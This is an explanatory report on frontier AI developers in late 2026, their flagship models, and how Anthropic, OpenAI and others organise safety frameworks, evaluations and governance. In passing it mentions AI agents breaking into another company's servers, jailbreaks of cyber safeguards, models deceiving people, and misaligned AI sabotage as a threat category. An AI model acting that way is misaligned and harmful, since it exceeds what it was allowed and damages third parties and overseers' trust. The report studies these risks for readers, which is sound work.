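# Frontier AI developers' flagship models and how each company organises safety

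## The main model developers and the work of a safety function

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese. The abilities that make their models useful could also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and a model may act in ways its developer didn't intend. A developer's safety function is the people, rules and decisions it uses to find and limit these dangers. Companies organise this work differently, and some changed their arrangements during 2026, so any description of them should state the date it applies to.

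### Models, families and weights

ChatGPT is a product, with a web page, an app and user accounts. It uses a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and computes a reply piece by piece. The function's output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training to improve the replies. Once training ends, the weights are a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, train it further, and remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

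Developers offer their models in families. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the more efficient Sol for everyday work. Prices within a family can differ widely. A price comparison in Franzen's VentureBeat article *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026) lists Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens of input for shorter prompts (a token is a word or a piece of one). The larger model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) costs $8, eighty times as much. A developer's flagship is the most capable model it currently offers. Safety staff give it most of their attention because a new dangerous ability is most likely to appear there first.

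Most flagships are hosted models. Users send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs, and have no access to the weights. This lets the developer filter requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these powers over the downloaded copies.

Developers also use restricted release, in which only selected users get access, often for a few weeks before everyone else. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October 2026 while it worked on the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*), then opened access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic uses restriction as a standing arrangement. It says Claude Fable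 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The same weights can therefore carry different risks, depending on the safeguards and on who has access.

### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models in November. xAI, whose models SpaceX now launches, is slightly behind. Grok 4.7 came out in September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, with a limited rollout to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

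For Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the table gives a model from Franzen's price list of 10 November, which may not be the developer's flagship. DeepSeek's model is labelled "Flash", a name developers usually give to a faster and cheaper model in a family. The last column is based on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, compares nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. "API" means a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model.

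| Developer | Model | Access | Safety framework published (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | Fable hosted, for all users; Mythos restricted to approved organisations | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted: ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex, API | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | Hosted: Gemini app, Search, API; a cybersecurity version restricted to selected defenders | Yes |
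| xAI | Grok 4.7 | API | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | API; an outside host, Together AI, sells access to Muse Spark Open | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | API | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | API | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | API | No |

A company that sells API access may also publish a model's weights, as the three Chinese developers in the table have done with many earlier models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts Amazon's and Microsoft's safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its count does not include Moonshot or Mistral, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

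### Five jobs

Companies give their safety teams different names and often merge or split them. The work is more stable and divides fairly well into five jobs.

Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers look for training methods that produce honest and obedient behaviour, and for ways to detect when training has failed, for instance by studying the model's internal computations (interpretability) or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The value of detection is disputed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that "detection is not prevention", because a company that catches its model deceiving people still has to know how to train one that does not.

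Dangerous-capability evaluations test what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. METR found that the dangers companies' policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Evaluators use question sets, simulated tasks, and human uplift trials, which compare how far people get with and without the model. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, with uplift trials on novices, a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge, and tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The hard part is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, so evaluators who want to measure its knowledge need a version that doesn't refuse, good tools, and several attempts.

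Safeguards limit harm from a model in use. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusals. Developers also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that scan requests and replies, monitoring of accounts over time, and identity checks for users who want sensitive help.

Weight security protects a model's files from theft by outsiders or staff. A thief gets the model without its filters and account checks, and can train away its refusals, so these safeguards depend on keeping the files secure. For an open-weight model, this work largely ends at release.

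Governance determines who advises, who decides and who oversees. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's analysis of threats, but the leadership can override the group. When evaluators find a problem that could delay a valuable product, the outcome depends on whom they report to and whether that person can block the release.

The nine common elements that METR identified in companies' policies concern thresholds, tests, protective measures, conditions for stopping, accountability and revision. They do not include alignment research, so a company could satisfy most of them and still know little about how to give its models the right goals. The policies mainly commit companies to measuring dangerous abilities and containing them.

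### From training to release

A hypothetical company, Larch, is about to train its next flagship model, Larch 3. Its governance staff have already published a safety framework that lists the model abilities the company worries about. Its security team has decided which employees may access the weights and where copies may be stored.

During pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Evaluators test saved intermediate versions every few weeks to find dangerous abilities before the phase ends, and record the results in internal notes. Then, in post-training, Larch teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Alignment researchers do most of their work in this phase. They write a behaviour specification, which Larch publishes, and check whether the model follows it, even in tests that contain no sign of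 supervision.

Larch's programmers want to use a new model as soon as it works. This internal deployment can begin weeks before public release, and it brings its own risks because the model may get access to the company's code and servers before the safeguards are finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use. Before internal deployment at Larch, the evaluators finish their main tests and give a capability report to an advisory group. The security team limits what the model can access.

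Meanwhile, the safeguards team builds filters and pays outside specialists to try to get past them. It then reports which attempts succeeded and what it fixed. The advisory group reads both reports and recommends what to do, and the chief executive decides. A committee of the board may ask questions or, in some companies, object. Companies usually keep the record of the decision private.

Developers publish a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 is fairly typical. It covers training data, internal deployment, safeguards and threat analysis, along with tests of the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity abilities and its capacity to improve AI systems. Larch publishes its card on the day of release. The safeguards team then watches for abuse, and the evaluators retest the model from time to time because users find ways to get more out of a model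 than its makers did.

### How a safety framework turns a test into a decision

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will not take a certain step until specific protections work. Larch's rules on cyberattacks are an example.

Larch's safety work begins with a threat model, a story of how harm could happen. In this one, a criminal with little training uses Larch 3 to shut down a hospital. Larch uses the story to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the story becomes realistic. The threshold here is that the model "can take over a well-defended company network without human help".

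Nobody can test that directly on real companies, so the evaluators build twenty simulated networks and agree in advance that five successful takeovers will count as crossing the threshold. An intermediate version of Larch 3 manages one. The finished model manages three, which is below the threshold, but succeeds on eight when the team gives it better hacking tools and several attempts at each network. Eight is the relevant figure because real attackers would also bring tools and try again. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared contain a commitment to this kind of full elicitation. Without one, a company could stop at three and truthfully report that its model had passed.

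Now that the model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires Larch to block requests for help with attacks, check the identity of professional defenders who need such help, and protect the weights well enough to keep out organised criminals. Larch must also show that these measures work. The outside specialists find four ways round the filter in two weeks. Larch closes them and repeats the exercise, and the specialists find no others.

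Larch must now decide whether to release the model to everyone with the filter on, offer it only to verified defenders, or hold it back. A more dangerous model could have required safeguards even earlier. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, has two levels. At "High", safeguards against misuse must be in place before deployment. At "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The reasoning is that a sufficiently dangerous model is a hazard even on the company's own servers, where someone could steal it or staff could use it.

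The link between the score and the threshold is the weak point. Larch's choice of five networks rather than three is a judgement, though an outsider could at least check whether the company kept to it. Many companies prefer qualitative thresholds. Microsoft defends these as more flexible while the science is young, which is a fair point because a fixed test can go out of date within months. But a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" leaves the interpretation to a company that would like to release its product. According to METR, xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely much more on numbers. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. However, a measurable threshold helps only if breaching it leads to action, and the institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach to a decision on deployment.

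### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies. Each company would publish a framework saying how it measures severe risks and at what point those risks would be, in the UK government's words, "deemed intolerable". If a company could not reduce the risks sufficiently, it would not develop or deploy the system, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The deadline for the frameworks was the next summit, in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

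Four more companies joined later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver and G42. The other two were Magic and NVIDIA. The six original signatories not counted are Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes IBM's document as a summary of existing governance practices and Samsung's as a framework for on-device AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original sixteen.

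All twelve policies contain measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven cover the security of the weights. Only nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Since then, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which was previously voluntary. However, the Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, and some had made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

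## Anthropic and the Claude models

Anthropic adopted the first safety framework in September 2023, and in February 2026 it withdrew the framework's unconditional promise to pause. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

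Anthropic's models are all named Claude. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists five that customers could use in early December: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Haiku is the smallest. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model, which is the flagship.

### From Mythos to Fable 5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that only a consortium of technology companies got access, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted the general-purpose model because it worried about the model's skill at finding software flaws and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands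 of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Willison, an independent programmer, agreed with the restriction but expected similar abilities to spread before long.

Two months later Anthropic decided that it could offer a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 June, describes the safeguards that made this possible. When a request to Fable 5 touched certain subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it set the safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.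 In collaboration with the US government, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later another part of that government, the Commerce Department, used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic argued that it had no choice because the order was so broad, and on 12 June it switched both models off for all customers. Its weaker models stayed available.

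Anthropic said officials were worried about a jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) for cybersecurity tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig recorded Anthropic's reply that the problem was narrow and that the government had sent no detailed written support for its position. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, any reliable jailbreak of Fable gives users part of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

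Anthropic still kept the arrangement. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By the launch of version 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic had expanded the separate cybersecurity and life sciences programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. Seven months earlier, only a short list of partners had access. Anthropic's reason for the split is that biomedical researchers and people who defend software have good uses for abilities that others could use to cause serious harm.

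### Teams, decisions and the Trust

Anthropic divides its safety work among several teams. The alignment science and interpretability teams do alignment research, the Frontier Red Team runs dangerous-capability evaluations, and the safeguards team builds the protections around models in use. Anthropic set out its plan for those protections in 2024. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, check requests and replies in real time. A model that needs little compute also scans conversations afterwards and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, staff adjust the system and retrain the classifiers against it.

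One employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026). The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and ensures that safety work has enough resources. The officer also interprets unclear passages, which gives one person a lot of discretion. As a check on this, employees can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose to send the report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

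The officer and the chief executive together decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is good enough and what the company will do with the model. They then inform the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if a major reason for going ahead is that rival models already pose a similar danger, so that Anthropic's own model adds little risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

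The Trust exists to hold the company to its mission. Fortune's October 2026 article "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." describes its powers under the share filing of 26 October. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

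Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The Trust strongly influences who sits on the board but has less influence over the safety rules. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and Anthropic only has to consult the Trust.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began as a set of conditions on the company itself. Version 2.2 (2025) describes a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could do catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to raise its safeguards to the matching level.

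Anthropic loosened the details of its Responsible Scaling Policy well before it gave up the promise. In October 2024 it admitted some lapses in the policy's first year: it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as repeated attempts. Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In May 2025, the month it first deployed a model with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The company gave technical reasons for these changes, and some were good. Frequent deadlines, for example, had pushed its teams towards hurried testing, but the changes also made the policy easier to satisfy.

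Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy covers four dangers:

- help with known types of chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training
- help with new types of such weapons, at a level that could replace rare human experts
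- misaligned AI systems with enough access to carry out serious sabotage
- AI that automates research, above all research on AI itself

For each danger, Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious standards for the industry. It writes of these standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, the industry standard would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to keep out well-funded thieves. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

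Anthropic replaced the old promise with duties to plan and to report. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not firm commitments. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is for the company's own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two early goals, including the launch of a group of unconventional security research projects. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

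Anthropic has amended the policy four times since the rewrite, and version 3.4 is the latest on its list.

| Version | In force from (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces industry recommendations, Roadmaps and Risk Reports in place of the unconditional pledge |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
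| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust approve the choice of outside reviewers and request reviews; guarantees it regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reporting on a single model between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; requires public notice of redactions; lets reports stop at a date up to 30 days before publication; lets several reviewers divide a report |

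Version 3.2 matters most for outside scrutiny because the Trust must now approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without that approval, the company could choose friendly ones. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic may redact the report they see only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

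A full review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic has already gone further than this requires. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had much better access than a reader of the public report, though Anthropic still supplied the evidence.

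### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models and conduct up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low". The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The other increase was for known types of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had found a gap in its own safeguards.

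Contractors held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The February report came out during this period, so its rating was based on a protection that was partly missing. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger. Still, the stricter version 2.2 was in force for most of those eleven months, and its wording didn't help because nobody had noticed the gap.

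In the report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model it calls Model 2. It is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and Anthropic has no plans to release it. A Risk Report goes beyond a system card here, because a system card normally accompanies a release and so would not have covered Model 2.

Anthropic's rules on internal models mostly apply after staff have begun to use them. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it must then assess whether the decision to deploy the model internally still seems reasonable. A private check can come first, since the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions,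 but the public learns about such decisions later, if at all. Rojas reported that Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

Anthropic was least sure of its rating for automated research, which stayed at "low". Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The best task-based tests no longer help much, because the models score close to the maximum. Anthropic had already written in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older policy's threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more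 subjective judgement than it liked.

Anthropic's models would cross the current threshold if either of two conditions were met. The first is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress had doubled in speed, with two years of progress happening in one, and automation was a plausible main cause, so that further acceleration seemed likely. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

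This test is demanding, and version 3.4 clarified what it excludes. If AI doubled the speed of research compared with what people could do alone, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. That makes sense if the danger is a runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be doing most of the research at a company that is still officially below the threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding is not enough to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed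 much to the research.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the document a moderately positive update, provided Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those reported and had not expected the company to admit all of them. Readers of the public version cannot check for such omissions, so it matters who reviews the full text.

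### The charge of a broken promise

Critics can cite Anthropic's own documents. In 2025 the company promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but in 2026 it wrote that it could not commit unilaterally to its standard for the industry. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after saying that it could no longer easily rule out having crossed the research threshold. It would be a slight overstatement, at least for this threshold, to say that Anthropic removed a limit just before reaching it. Once a model crossed the threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it understood and had reduced the risks from misaligned models, and Anthropic published a report of this kind for Opus 4.6 without waiting to cross the threshold.

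The introduction to version 3.0 defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It says that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

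Two of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, in an appendix, and both apply only to models that have crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic promises to hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not. Neither condition fits a close race between companies that do not trust each other's safeguards, so the commitments are weakest in the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

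Amodei's wider defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is what he calls a race to the top. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits, and competitors then copy the practice to hire the same people. This works best for a company in the lead. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, but believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He considers a general halt unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that the company would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

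A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post illustrates Anthropic's bet with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. Then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic's competitors would continue at the same speed without it, which critics dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices far from sufficient, so he thinks the trade is a poor one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an early pause in AI research and development, partly to show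 China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

The charge is fair based on the texts, because Anthropic made an unconditional promise and replaced it with weaker ones. Whether it was right to do so depends on how competitors and governments would respond if it stopped, and no frontier developer has tried stopping.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports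 that several other prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before. "AISN #81" also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk.

### The slowdown of November 2026

Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

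In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

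As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a stronger one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters have estimated how much delay these steps would cause. Lifland's group used its own model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI). The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe them for as long as rapid progress lasts.

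| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
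| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The training delay has so little effect because other research continues. Amodei says smaller-scale work will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. A waiting period is similarly limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland thinks that model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Even so, the estimates are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to a car near a cliff in thick fog slowing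 from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

The forecasts measure delay, while Anthropic says it wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. Six weeks might be enough to close particular security holes, and transferring more than 100 people could have effects that outlast the delay, but outsiders will find it hard to judge these benefits. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January. Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the company, but Anthropic decides when to resume.

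## OpenAI and the GPT models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by chief executive Sam Altman, slowed the training of a flagship model three months before Anthropic did. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had broken into another company's servers. In August it found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI paused part of its training, tightened its controls and released Astra on 3 September. That summer it also put its safety teams under a research executive, and its head of safety systems left. The company has filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

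### The current models

OpenAI's model names combine a generation number with a word for the model's place in the family. In the GPT-5.6 generation, Sol was the top model, with Terra and Luna below it. GPT-6 added Astra above Sol. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI has since concentrated on offering similar ability for less money, first with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

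OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that users on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got both models that day. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that this is a fifth less than before and the same as Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2. Some early testers were disappointed and described unproductive loops, tasks that ended too early and confusing answers. Keverenge reports that OpenAI said some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

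These models are hosted, but OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss, an older and weaker family, after testing how dangerous a deliberately altered copy could become.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. At launch, only a small group of testers could use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users could ask Astra to check code for security flaws but not to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. OpenAI varies what different customers can do with Astra, whereas Anthropic gives its restricted version a separate name. The 6.2 models came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says may interfere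 with some legitimate security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). The company also has a commercial reason to widen access, because it sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported.

### The safety teams since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams. Safety Systems covered models already in use, Preparedness studied the dangerous abilities of the next frontier models, and Superalignment researched how to control future systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power. The team lasted about a year, and OpenAI later closed two other teams. The dates in the table come mainly from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

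| Team | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
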